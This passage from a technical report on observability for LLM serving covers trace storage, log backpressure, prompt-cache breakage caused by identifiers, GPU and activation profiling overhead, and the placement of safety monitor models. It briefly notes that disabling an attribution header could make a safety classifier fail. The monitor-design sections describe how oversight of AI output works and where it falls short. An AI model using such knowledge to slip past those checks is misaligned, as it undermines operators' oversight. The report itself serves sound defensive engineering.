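| Further disk writes to log the tokens | 250 KB/s |
| Trace size per request | 4.6 MB on average, 27.46 MB at most |
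| Reading GPU metrics every 20 milliseconds | Under 0.1% more time per decoding step, 16 KB/s of a 64 GB/s link |

A decoding step produces one new token for each request in the batch. The GPU figures come from replays of recorded requests, not from live use. A later section covers GPU profilers that can add much more overhead.

Storage is the largest item. At 4.6 megabytes per request, an operator with a million requests a day produces 4.6 terabytes of traces daily. Keeping them for 30 days takes 138 terabytes, or 1.38 terabytes with a 1% sample. LiteLLM's *Database Sizing* gives a much lower estimate of 1 to 2 kilobytes per logged request, or about ten times that with prompts included. But a LiteLLM request is a single model call, whereas an XPerf request is a whole agent task, which averages 17 calls for the coding agent.

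Agent traces are large partly because they store the same text many times. At each step, the coding agent's prompt contains everything from the earlier steps. If every step adds k tokens and the program logs the full prompt of each of n calls, it writes

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. For 17 calls that is 153k, nine times the 17k that were actually new. A program could log only the new part of each prompt, with a reference to the previous call. This works as long as the agent only ever appends to its prompt. If it shortens or rewrites the earlier text, the program has to log the full prompt again.

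A sensible default for order 1182 would be to keep times, token counts, tool names and error codes for every request, but the full text only for a random sample and for requests that a check has flagged. By LiteLLM's estimate, the short records for the three model calls take 3 to 6 gigabytes per million requests. Keeping less text also exposes less customer data. Dapper recorded the names of calls between programs but, for security and privacy, left out their content unless a developer chose to add it.

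### What happens when the log store stalls

The system that receives traces and logs will eventually be slow or unreachable. When it can't accept more data, the sender has to wait, store the data itself or discard it. Engineers call this pressure on the sender backpressure.

If a server produces 10 megabytes of log records a second and the log store stops responding for ten minutes, the server will have 6 gigabytes of records it can't send.

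| How the program writes | During the ten minutes | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking: each request waits until the store confirms | Requests hang, then time out | The service, but no confirmed records |
| Background queue without a size limit | Requests continue while memory use grows by 6 GB | All queued records if the program crashes or runs out of memory |
| Bounded queue of 1 GB that drops records when full | Requests continue | About 5 GB of records |
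| Separate storage: a file on local disk, which another process forwards | Requests continue until the disk is full | Records on that machine if its disk fails |

The two tail sampling rows in Zhang and colleagues' experiment show the same tradeoff. Blocking export saved more traces than background export, but it reduced peak throughput by 42%, compared with 14% for background export.

A bounded queue is usually the best choice for ordinary traces because, at worst, it loses data rather than taking down the service. But queues fill when the system is overloaded or failing, so the missing records are often the ones an engineer most wants to see. The program should count dropped records and report the number as a metric, so that engineers can tell lost records from low activity.

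Ordinary tracing tools also lose unsent spans when a program crashes, because they keep them in the program's own memory, as Zhang and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper. Hindsight keeps them in memory that a second process can still read after a crash, although a hardware failure would destroy them.

A larger queue helps only with short interruptions. The time until it overflows is its size divided by the difference between the incoming and outgoing rates. If records arrive at 10 megabytes a second and the store accepts 9, a 1-gigabyte queue fills in 17 minutes, and a 10-gigabyte queue in just under three hours. After that the operator has to produce less data or buy a faster store.

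The LiteLLM gateway queues its records of what each customer spends. When the queue reaches a threshold, the gateway combines new entries instead of adding them one by one. This keeps the totals needed for billing but loses the detail about single requests that an operator would need to find out what an agent did.

### When the operator may not drop records

A law, a contract or the operator's own rules may require a complete record of certain actions, such as every refund. Such a requirement rules out sampling those actions, as well as using a queue that drops records or one held only in memory, which a crash would empty.

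The agent program then has to write the audit record to durable storage and wait for confirmation before it makes the refund. If the storage doesn't confirm, the refund has to wait or fail, so a stalled audit log stops refunds. No queue can avoid this, because a refund that didn't wait would be made without a record.

The operator can keep such stoppages rare by making the audit record small and keeping it separate from everything else. At 1 kilobyte per refund and ten refunds a second, the audit record takes almost four months to fill a 100-gigabyte disk. If the same disk also receives 10 megabytes a second of ordinary logs, it fills in less than three hours and refunds stop. With separate disks, the system can keep answering questions about deliveries even if the audit log is down.

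The program may crash after writing the record but before making the refund, so it should write one record before the refund and another after it. If the second record is missing, staff know to check that refund. A single disk can also fail, so a strict record-keeping duty may require a copy on a second machine before the refund goes ahead. The refund then has to wait for a network round trip.

If the operator is required to record full prompts and answers, the records will be large. The operator then needs a log store that can handle the busiest hour, and has to turn new requests away when the store falls behind.

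### A log table that slowed model requests

Even safely stored logs can slow a service if people search them on the system that serves customers. For each request, LiteLLM writes a row to a "spend logs" table, which its dashboard uses to show who spent what. LiteLLM's *Using at Scale (1M+ rows in DB)* warns that once this table has more than a million rows, heavy queries on it can slow down model requests. A service with ten requests a second reaches that size in about 28 hours.

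LiteLLM responded by disabling usage tracking in the dashboard for such large tables. It recommends exporting the logs to cloud storage and analysing them there. Operators can also stop writing these logs to the database, which LiteLLM says helps prevent failed health checks.

Model requests depend on the log database because the gateway also uses it to check customers' keys and record their spending. A log query that occupies the database can therefore delay a customer's key check. Writing log rows can also slow responses. An early edition of LiteLLM's *Best Practices for Production* reports that median response time improved by 70% in testing when a separate server did the writing.

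*Announcing Componentized Deployments* (Kortam, 2026) describes a typical incident in which a company ran two copies of the gateway and its dashboard requested two years of usage figures. The gateway had to add up about 730 days of data across users, keys and models on the same event loop that handled model requests and health checks. While this calculation kept the loop busy, the health checks timed out, and the hosting platform terminated a working copy of the gateway that was still serving customers.

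LiteLLM now offers a version that runs the gateway, the management functions and the dashboard as separate services, each with its own health checks. In this version, the same two-year query can block only the management service. Operators can also add a read replica, a second copy of the database that answers queries while the original handles writes. Kortam calls the split version experimental, and the single program remains the default.

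Even with this separation, all copies of the gateway still write their spending records to the main database, and a read replica does not reduce competition between writes there. LiteLLM therefore also recommends writing these records in batches and deleting old logs.

### When errors trigger more logging

Logging that uses few resources on a normal day can use many more when many requests fail at once. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the outage to a change in database permissions that made a query return duplicate rows. The duplicates doubled the size of a configuration file for the company's bot detection model. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in the software that routes traffic, and that software failed. Monitoring did not cause the outage. Most traffic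 was flowing normally again after about three hours.

But Cloudflare's debugging and observability tools did add to the harm. They automatically attach extra information to unexpected errors, and there were so many errors that this used a large amount of processor time, which also slowed responses from the content delivery network. Prince gives no figures for the processor time or the delay, so it is unclear how much the tools affected users.

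Suppose collecting the details of one error takes 20 milliseconds of processor time. If one request in 1,000 fails, that averages 0.02 milliseconds per request, too little for an overhead test to detect. The average rises to 10 milliseconds, 500 times as much, if half of all requests fail, when the servers may already be overloaded by retries.

AI systems are especially exposed to this because their error messages can be huge. According to LiteLLM, an error from a model provider may repeat the entire request, so an upload of several megabytes can produce log lines that take seconds to format. LiteLLM now cuts such lines to about 4,000 characters by default, except in debug mode.

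Limiting the number of detailed reports addresses the same problem. A program could collect full details for the first ten errors of each kind per minute and only count the rest. Cloudflare has promised to stop error reports from overwhelming its systems. Hindsight limits each kind of trigger separately. In one test, Zhang and colleagues included a faulty trigger that fired on half of all requests, and the system still captured nearly all the traces that two rarer triggers flagged.

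## Keeping monitoring data out of the model's prompt

Logs and traces normally travel separately from the model's input, so they can delay the model but don't change its input. Sometimes, however, monitoring data ends up in the prompt. For example, an engineer who wants to match logged prompts with their traces might put a line such as "Request 7f3a91" at the top of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The line is only about ten tokens long, but in a 50,000-token prompt it can force the engine to process the other 49,990 tokens again on every call.

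### Why one changed token affects everything after it

In each layer, a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token in the prompt, the key and the value, which later tokens draw on. In the first layer, these depend only on the token and its position. But each layer's output for a token mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the next layer computes its keys and values from that output. Changing the first token therefore changes the keys and values of the whole prompt from the second layer on. The prefix cache stores these keys and values, so the engine can't reuse them after such a change.

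The open-source inference engine vLLM keeps track of this with hashes, short fingerprints computed from data. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine divides a prompt into blocks and computes each block's hash from its tokens and the hash of the block before it. With 16 tokens per block, a 50,000-token prompt has 3,125 blocks. A new identifier in the first block changes that block's hash and therefore every later block's hash. If the identifier were in block 3,000 instead, the first 2,999 blocks would still match.

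On the API for Anthropic's Claude models, an identifier can also prevent reuse of the text before it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the service stores a cache entry only at a "breakpoint", and that the entry covers everything up to that point. If a timestamp sits just before the only breakpoint, no later request matches the entry, and the unchanged text before the timestamp has no separate entry. The customer then pays to write to the cache on every request and never reads from it. Putting the breakpoint at the end of the unchanging text avoids this.

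### Claude Code's attribution block

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caused this problem on many servers by adding a short "attribution block" to the start of the system prompt. According to Anthropic's guide for gateway operators, the block contains the program's version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation, which Anthropic and cloud providers use to attribute requests. The documentation for SGLang, another open-source engine, describes the block as a line that begins with "x-anthropic-billing-header". Despite its name, the line is text inside the prompt, not an HTTP header, which is a labelled field sent with a web request but separate from its content.

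Anthropic's endpoint removes the block before processing the prompt, to keep it from interfering with caching. But developers can also connect Claude Code to a gateway or to a model on their own machines. The software there often had no rule for removing the block, so the model received it with the rest of the prompt.

Before version 2.1.181, the block also included a token that changed with every request. Each turn of a conversation therefore began differently, so the engine had to recompute the system prompt and the entire history. Since that version, the block has stayed the same throughout a conversation when requests go to a custom address. Users of older versions can omit the block by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_ATTRIBUTION_HEADER=0`, although doing so could make a safety classifier fail, as a later section describes. According to vLLM's *Claude Code*, vLLM versions after 0.17.1 handle the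 changing token automatically.

The fix may not let a self-hosted server share cached instructions between conversations, because the fingerprint comes from the conversation and two conversations can still start differently.

Gateways can also prevent Anthropic's endpoint from stripping the attribution block, because the block must arrive unchanged as the first entry in the list of system texts. If a gateway puts its own line in front, the block reaches the model and the cache. Merging the block and the instructions into one entry is worse, because the endpoint then treats the whole entry as attribution and discards it, so the model doesn't receive the instructions.

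### Where the "90% slower" figure comes from

People often repeat that the attribution block makes local models, which run on the user's own computer, 90% slower. The figure appears in a heading in Unsloth's guide *How to Run Local LLMs with Claude Code*, which gives no measurement, hardware or baseline for it. "90% slower" could mean that a reply takes nearly twice as long or ten times as long. The figure is best treated as a user report.

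There is a proper measurement of the effect on time to first token. Kosec, Dhanani and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Tokens and Tools*, sent a 52,000-token prompt to a server running NVIDIA's Dynamo software:

| Start of the prompt | Time to first token |
|---|---|
| Stable | 168 ms |
| Varying attribution line | 912 ms |
| Attribution line removed by the server | 169 ms |

The varying line made the wait 5.4 times as long. A whole turn slows down by a smaller factor, because generating the reply takes as long as before. Kosec and colleagues describe the line as constant within a session, so the extra 744 milliseconds should occur only at the start of a new session. A token that changes on every request would add that delay to every turn.

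Other faults can easily be confused with the effect of the line, as a user's report from a Mac Studio shows. In *Why Self-Hosted Claude Code Was 15x Slower Than It Should Be*, Vinay describes cutting follow-up turns from about 100 seconds to about 70 by stripping the line. They fell to 7 or 8 seconds only after a second repair made the engine keep its cache between requests, which it had not been doing. The first 30-second improvement is therefore unexplained, since a stable prompt should not have helped without that cache. Vinay reconstructed the timings afterwards, so they are weak evidence for the effect of the line alone.

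### Forty turns with and without the cache

Suppose a coding agent sends the same 50,000-token prefix on each of 40 turns, less than five minutes apart, so that the cache doesn't expire. If P is the length of the prefix, n the number of turns, w the price of writing a token to the cache and r the price of reading one, the prefix costs

P × w + (n − 1) × P × r

with a working cache. If an identifier changes the prefix on every turn, it costs n × P × w. In tokens, the service processes 50,000 afresh in the first case and 2,000,000 in the second. At Anthropic's prices in early December 2026, with the standard five-minute cache, the prefix costs:

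| Model | Working cache | Caching switched off | Prefix changes every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.03 | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.32 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.64 | $8.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.89 | $16.00 | $20.00 |

A cache that never matches costs 25% more than no cache, because Anthropic charges extra for cache writes. The identifier has the largest effect on Fable 5.2, where it makes the prefix about 22 times as expensive because cache reads cost only a fortieth of the normal input price.

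The table leaves out the replies and the growth of the conversation. If Opus 5.5 writes 500 tokens per turn, the replies add $0.40 in every case, so the whole session costs about ten times as much with the changing prefix ($10.40 instead of $1.04). If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the input for Opus 5.5 costs $1.00 with a working cache and $14.10 without cache matches, because the identifier also forces the service to reprocess the history.

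An operator with its own GPUs loses time and capacity instead. On the server that Kosec and colleagues tested, recomputing a prefix of this size on 39 follow-up turns would add about 29 seconds of waiting. During that time, the GPU would also have less capacity for other users' requests.

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, tested the position of an identifier with real agents. The agents answered research questions by searching the web, with a system prompt of 10,000 tokens and 40 sessions per condition. In the baseline, a random identifier at the start of the system prompt prevented all reuse. The table shows how much less the sessions cost when the researchers moved or removed it:

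| Model | Identifier at the end of the system prompt | No identifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 38% |

Moving the identifier to the end of the system prompt saved about as much as deleting it, but Lumer and colleagues note that the system prompt was large relative to the rest of the conversation. In a long coding session, the history can be much larger, and an identifier at the end of the system prompt still comes before all of it.

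### When every request still succeeds

A broken cache produces no error messages. In July 2026, a fault in the LiteLLM gateway multiplied some customers' bills while their requests kept returning correct answers. The cause was a formatting change unrelated to monitoring, but a request identifier in the prompt would also break the cache without causing errors.

*Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), LiteLLM's own account, traces the problem to a change in Claude Code, which in May began inserting system messages in the middle of conversations. Older Claude models on one of Amazon's interfaces rejected requests containing these messages. On 4 July LiteLLM released a version that avoided the rejections by moving the messages into the system prompt at the top. A new message arrived about every three turns and changed the text in front of the whole conversation, so the cached conversation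 could no longer be reused.

For the customers who reported the problem, the cache hit rate in active sessions fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose two- to threefold. These figures fit together reasonably well. At the prices the report gives, a cache read costs 0.1 times the normal input price and a write 1.25 times. If every miss leads to a write, the average input token at a 90% hit rate costs

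0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.215

times the normal price. At 45% it costs 0.73 times, and at 25% 0.96 times, so input became 3.4 to 4.5 times as expensive. Total spending rose less, presumably because it includes output tokens, whose price doesn't depend on the cache.

LiteLLM had tested the change with single requests, which showed that requests that used to fail now succeeded. These tests couldn't detect a lost cache, which only shows up on later turns. The company's automated tests and monitoring also didn't track the number of tokens read from the cache. A customer noticed the higher spending on 6 July and reported it on 8 July, and LiteLLM released a fix on 10 July. Its weekly tests now run many multi-turn sessions at once and fail if cache reads, latency or spending leave their normal range.

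### Put identifiers in transport headers

An identifier in an HTTP header reaches the gateway without becoming part of the prompt. Claude Code already sends some identifiers this way, including those for an agent and its parent, which Anthropic suggests using to attribute costs when one agent starts another. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes custom headers for customer names and project tags.

For order 1182, the agent program can send the trace identifier in a header with each model call and record the identifier on the span that holds the prompt. The engineer can then find the prompt from the trace, and the prompt doesn't change. Headers need testing too, because some proxies reject unknown ones. For that reason, Claude Code by default sends its newer headers, which carry details such as tool durations, only when it connects directly to Anthropic's API.

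Sometimes the model needs a changing value, such as the current time. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* recommends putting it in the newest user message. On later turns, the program has to leave the old value where it is, since updating it would invalidate the cache for everything after it.

### Inspect prompts without rewriting them

A gateway that checks prompts for attacks or personal data should read a copy and forward the original bytes, because even decoding a request and encoding it again can break the cache. Anthropic warns that some programming languages, including Go and Swift, can write the fields of a tool call in a random order, which changes the text but not its meaning.

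Gateways can also remove the markers that tell the API what to cache. If the request still succeeds, Anthropic bills the entire conversation history as uncached input on every turn. Rewriting earlier messages can make requests fail, because the API may reject a model's saved reasoning if the conversation no longer matches the one that produced it.

Operators who have to change the text, for example to keep card numbers away from the model, should replace a given number with the same placeholder on every turn. A new random placeholder each turn would have the same effect as a request identifier.

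### Alert on the cache hit rate

The cache hit rate is the share of input tokens that the service reads from the cache:

hit rate = cache reads / (cache reads + cache writes + other input)

Anthropic's API returns all three counts with every response, so an operator can add them to the short record of each request. In the Opus example with a growing conversation, the hit rate is 97% with a stable prefix and 0% with a changing one.

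Real coding agents come close to the higher figure. SyFI TraceLab, an analysis of recorded coding-agent sessions, found that about 96% of prompt tokens came from the cache. Steps that followed a tool result reached 97% to 98%, but steps that followed a user's message reached only 83% to 84%, because people often pause long enough for the cache to expire. An alert should therefore track the two kinds of step separately, or a user's pause could look like a fault. An operator might, for example, investigate if tool-result steps stay below 90% for ten minutes. The drop LiteLLM's customers saw was large enough that such an alert would probably have caught it on the first day.

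A low cache hit rate can mean that something changed the prompt, that the cache expired, or that the prompt is too short to cache. Anthropic's diagnostics can tell these causes apart. The program sends the ID of the previous response with its next request, and the API reports the first difference between the two requests. Anthropic says that when the system prompt differs, the usual cause is a timestamp, a request ID or another value that changes with each request. OpenAI offers a similar comparison for its models.

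On a self-hosted server, an engineer can save two consecutive requests and compare them. Vinay found the changing attribution line this way within five minutes, after spending far longer studying the engine's code.

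## Collecting data from the inference engine and the GPU

Only the inference engine can supply the cache hit rate and many other numbers. An ordinary trace shows each model call for order 1182 as a single span of about 600 milliseconds. That time might consist of 150 milliseconds in a queue, 100 milliseconds of prefill (processing the prompt) and 50 decoding steps of 7 milliseconds each. If the span grows to 900 milliseconds, the trace doesn't show whether the queue got longer, the reply got longer or one step stalled.

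### What a request trace leaves out

Tracing works best when a request passes through many programs, because the spans then show which program was slow. In a model server, most of the work happens inside one program. A single decoding step can also serve dozens of requests, so it doesn't belong to any one trace.

In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) injected four kinds of fault into a vLLM service on eight GPU machines and tested whether 24 automated methods could find the cause. The two methods that relied on traces largely failed, while the two that combined several kinds of telemetry did best. Two methods of each kind are a small sample, but the result fits how these servers work.

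To explain a slow model call, operators want the queue length, the batch size and the amount of GPU memory in use. They may also need the run time of each GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Some monitors also need activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce its next token.

| Method | What it shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
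| Counters read at intervals | Queue length, batch size, memory, GPU power and clock speed | Misses short events |
| Vendor profilers, such as NVIDIA's Nsight Systems | Start and end of every GPU kernel | High overhead, often a restart |
| Framework tools, such as PyTorch's profiler and hooks | Model operations, activations | Can disable the engine's optimizations |
| eBPF, small programs attached to the operating system kernel | Scheduling, network traffic, calls to software libraries | Sees little inside the GPU |

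Reading counters disturbs the system least, because the engine or the GPU already keeps them. The dataset *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), for example, contains readings of GPU power, clock speed and throttling taken about every 100 milliseconds. If a decoding step takes 20 milliseconds, five steps pass between readings, so a single stalled step may go unnoticed.

eBPF programs run whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a call to a particular function. Zou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *ProfInfer*, used them to profile llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine, without changing or recompiling it, and report less than 4% overhead. But eBPF mainly shows the processor handing work to the GPU. The GPU carries out that work later, where standard eBPF probes can't easily follow it.

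### How a probe slows the GPU

The CPU launches GPU kernels without waiting for them to finish, so a timer around the launch measures only the launch. To time the computation this way, the program has to wait for the GPU to finish, which leaves the GPU idle until the next launch. If each kernel runs for 20 microseconds and each launch takes 5, waiting after every kernel adds 25% to the running time.

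Engines use CUDA graphs to avoid most kernel launches. The engine records the sequence of kernels for a decoding step once, then replays it with a single launch. Python code can't run in the middle of a replay, so a hook written in Python forces the engine to launch the kernels one by one.

Engines also use kernel fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results never reach the GPU's main memory. A probe that reads such a result has to break up the fused kernel or compute the result again. Attention scores, which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, are a common case. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) found that recomputing them increased the time between output tokens by 22.7%. A modified kernel that saved only the large scores increased it by 4.9%.

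Finally, data has to travel from GPU memory to the computer's main memory. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, separated the delay this causes from the loss of optimized execution. They extracted internal data from a small model while it processed 64 prompts of 128 tokens each:

| Method | GPU waits for copying | Optimized execution lost | Added time, prefill | Added time, decoding step |
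|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's built-in output | Yes | No | 106% | 11% |
| Python callbacks | Hardly | Yes | 22% | 64% |
| PyTorch hooks | Yes | Yes | 114% | 117% |
| DMI-Lib, their own tool | Hardly | No | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Waiting for copies slows prefill most, because prefill produces data for 8,192 tokens at once. A decoding step produces data for only 64 tokens but still needs many kernel launches, so losing the optimized path slows decoding more. DMI-Lib avoids both problems by copying the data into a reserved buffer on the GPU as part of the CUDA graph. A separate thread then moves it to main memory while the GPU continues. The percentages would probably be smaller for a big model, because the tested model had only 1.7 billion parameters and its steps were short.

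### What it costs to copy activations out

Yu and colleagues placed seven capture points in every layer of models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and measured an overhead of 34% to 60% for PyTorch hooks and 0.4% to 6.8% for DMI-Lib. In a live-serving test with just one request per second, an early version of IBM's plug-in vLLM Hook raised the time to first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds. That measurement is now out of date. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from November 2026 that captures data inside CUDA graphs by default, and it describes the decoding overhead as small.

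Even an efficient tool can't send more data than the link to main memory can carry. If each of a model's 32 layers outputs 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the outputs total 262 kilobytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a 50,000-token prompt. When Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 capture points in a test that only processed prompts, DMI-Lib collected data faster than the link could carry it, and its overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Discarding the data from some requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

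Saved activations also take up a lot of storage. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports about 3 terabytes of stored material from one research project, most of it activations and data derived from them. Saving the activations slowed text generation substantially, and the runs took weeks to months.

A monitor usually needs only a verdict, so analysing the activations on the GPU and sending out the result, often a few bytes per request, adds much less overhead than copying out the activations themselves. OrigaMI builds such analysis programs into the engine's CUDA graphs. Blum and colleagues ran nine of these programs one at a time on four models, and throughput fell by 1.84% on average. Running six together reduced it by 9.7%. One model ran slightly faster with some of the programs installed, which the researchers traced to memory alignment, the same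 kind of accident that distorted the compiler tests described earlier.

Analysis on the GPU can take memory away from customers' requests. In one test, sparse autoencoders, networks that translate activations into a much longer list of features, occupied 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. The engine could handle about 35 requests at once with the autoencoders running, and about 50 after OrigaMI switched them off and freed their memory. An operator who monitors only processor load would not see this loss of capacity.

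### LatencyPrism: light monitoring with deep tracing on demand

*LatencyPrism* (Du, Ren et al., 2026) argues that existing tools force operators to choose between depth, availability and visibility. Vendor profilers give precise kernel times but often require a restart, which interrupts the service. Framework tools show which model operation is running but can't detect another program on the same machine that is saturating the memory link. eBPF attaches to a live service but misses most GPU activity.

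LatencyPrism, which Alibaba has run on thousands of accelerators for over six months, combines these sources and attaches to engines that are already running. It normally stays in a light "sentinel" mode that records the batch size, the token counts and a few events. From these it predicts how long each decoding step should take. The prediction depends mainly on the batch size multiplied by the average conversation length, because each step reads the stored keys and values of every token in the batch's conversations. With 32 requests of 4,000 tokens each, a step reads the keys and values of 128,000 tokens, so it should take longer than a step for 32 short requests.

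The system then computes

error = max(0, (actual time − predicted time) / actual time)

and averages it over ten steps. A step that takes 25 milliseconds instead of 20 has an error of 0.2. If the average exceeds a limit derived from normal operation, LatencyPrism raises an alarm and can switch to deep tracing, which records Python calls and GPU kernels.

Sentinel mode reduced throughput by less than 0.5% and increased latency by less than 0.1%. Deep tracing has an overhead of about 7%. In tests with artificial faults, the alarm caught 99.9% of abnormal cases and wrongly flagged 0.59% of normal ones. If that false alarm rate applies to each decoding step, the alarm would flag about 25,000 healthy steps a day on an engine that runs 50 steps a second. Operators should therefore limit how often an alarm can start deep tracing.

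A simpler fixed limit of 15% produced no false alarms in the same tests and caught 99.3% of the abnormal cases. Du and colleagues prefer the adaptive limit because no single limit suits every workload. The fixed limit may well be better for an operator with one stable workload.

The alarm mainly monitors decoding, because prefill times vary too much with cache hits. It could easily miss a request identifier that breaks the prefix cache, so operators still need a separate alert on the cache hit rate. Its baseline also comes from past data, so a fault present from the start may never trigger it.

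### Thirty seconds at a time

Another Alibaba system, Herschel, finds such long-standing faults without waiting for an alarm. It attaches to selected engines, records for about 30 seconds and detaches (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *Herschel*, 2026). Even in that short window, an engine typically completed more than 700 steps.

In tests on two models with 32 and 235 billion parameters, recording increased the time to first token by less than 0.5% and the time per output token by less than 7%. Most of the slowdown per output token came from tracing GPU kernels on the larger model. Without kernel tracing, the increase stayed below 1.5%. PyTorch's profiler slowed token generation more and wrote up to ten times as much data.

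The researchers also tested py-spy, a tool that inspects a Python program from outside. They set it to pause the program for each of its 100 samples a second. With this setting, py-spy slowed token generation more than Herschel's own recording of Python calls did, although it collected less detail. Observing a program from outside therefore does not always disturb it less.

One investigation collected data during only two windows. In the first, which lasted 25 seconds, accelerators were idle for 13.8 seconds while they waited for commands. The second covered the program that sends the commands and showed that it was creating storage objects before they were needed. Moving that work into the background raised prefill throughput by 3.3%.

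Herschel attaches by briefly pausing one of the engine's threads and making it load the recording code. Wang and colleagues attached and detached it 50 times without a hang or an interruption. Fifty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 6%, so an operator should first try such a tool on a server whose failure would do little harm.

### How measurement can change the answer

A probe that only reads activations can still alter them slightly. A fused kernel may hold an intermediate result in 32-bit precision, but a probe can force the engine to store it in the model's 16-bit format, so later operations start from a rounded number. Yu and colleagues found that most capture points did not change a small model's output at all, but probes on the attention queries and keys did in 16-bit mode. OrigaMI's read-only programs did not change any tokens in the output text.

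Monitoring may also change answers without changing the model, by adding requests to a shared server. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Extra requests can change the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together, and this can change the order of addition. In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a GPU adding a single row of four numbers splits the row between two of its processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four such rows, each processor can take whole rows, so it computes ((a + b) + c) + d.

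The difference is usually tiny, but it can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely, and every later token then builds on that choice. The AI company Thinking Machines demonstrated this in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

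Thinking Machines did not test monitoring load, so the effects described here are inferred. If a monitor model runs on the same engine as the agent, its requests enter the same batches as the agent's and change the batch size, which can change the agent's answer. Running the monitor on its own GPU avoids this direct effect, but any delay the monitor causes can still change which requests share a batch.

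Ordinary traffic already changes batch sizes all day, so monitoring would add to existing variation. There is also no obvious reason why different rounding should make answers worse on average. If one answer changes after monitoring starts, that is no evidence that monitoring caused the change, even at temperature 0.

Removing the variation slows inference. In a test by Thinking Machines, a model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 replies with ordinary kernels, 55 with a first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. Zhao and colleagues measured larger slowdowns on bigger models, where throughput fell by up to 74% and one decoding step took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4. Their system, CoRun, reduced the step to 32.6 milliseconds by processing each prompt alone and padding every decoding batch to the same size, which let it keep most of the fast kernels.

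Few operators need to accept the overhead of batch-invariant kernels for monitoring. If an auditor may later ask what the agent told a customer, the operator can store the reply in a few kilobytes. Replaying the request on a server with batch-invariant kernels might produce a different reply, because the original came from ordinary kernels.

### When to count and when to profile

Counters should run all the time on every server, as long as the full set fits the overhead budget. Anything that records individual kernels or Python calls should run for only about 30 seconds, on one or two servers. The operator can record Python calls first, then trace kernels in a second window if the cause is still unclear.

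At 7% overhead, one 30-second window per hour uses about 0.06% of a server's time. Customers on that server during the window still experience the full 7% slowdown, or about 25 milliseconds over the 50 decoding steps in the opening example.

Recording windows at random times are good at finding steady waste. A stall that happens once an hour has less than a 1% chance of falling into a given window, so to catch such stalls, recording should start when a counter leaves its normal range. Because this recording begins after the alarm, it will only catch stalls that last or come back.

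A safety monitor that has to check every request must run continuously rather than in windows. If it needs activations, it should analyse them on the GPU inside the CUDA graph, and the operator should count the monitor's time and memory as part of the permanent overhead.

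## Placing a monitor model before, alongside or after the answer

A monitor model can check a request before the main model starts, while it is generating, or after the user has read the answer. The placement can matter more than the monitor's speed. Depending on placement, the same 0.3-second check can add no delay before the first words of an answer or almost ten seconds.

### Five placements

Suppose a check takes 0.3 seconds, the first token arrives after 0.5 seconds and the full answer is ready after 10 seconds. The model keeps generating while the monitor runs, and chunks of output are one second long.

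| Placement | Text first appears | Answer complete | What the check can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input first | 0.8 s | 10.3 s | The whole answer and every tool call, if the request itself looks harmful |
| Input in parallel | 0.5 s | 10 s | The same, if the system holds text and tool calls until the verdict |
| Output in chunks | 1.8 s | 10.3 s | Everything from the flagged chunk onwards |
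| Whole output held | 10.3 s | 10.3 s | The whole answer |
| Review afterwards | 0.5 s | 10 s | Only later harm, such as the next step of a task |

A parallel input check adds no delay as long as it finishes before the first token. If the first token arrived after 0.5 seconds and the check took 0.8, the operator would have to hold the text for 0.3 seconds or show some of it unchecked. The model's work on blocked requests goes to waste, but that hardly matters if the monitor blocks one request in a thousand.

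Input checks miss failures that start from a harmless request. For example, when a customer asks about order 1182, nothing in the question indicates that the agent is about to refund the wrong person.

With chunks, text first appears after 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.8 seconds. The user may already have read several chunks when the monitor flags the next one. A flag at that point still limits the harm from long dangerous instructions, because their opening is of little use alone. It helps less when a later sentence shows that an earlier one was false.

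Holding the whole output lets the monitor judge the complete answer, and suits work that nobody is watching, such as an overnight report. A later review can't take back an answer, but it can stop a long task, prompt a correction to the customer or reveal a pattern across many conversations.

### Keeping up with a stream

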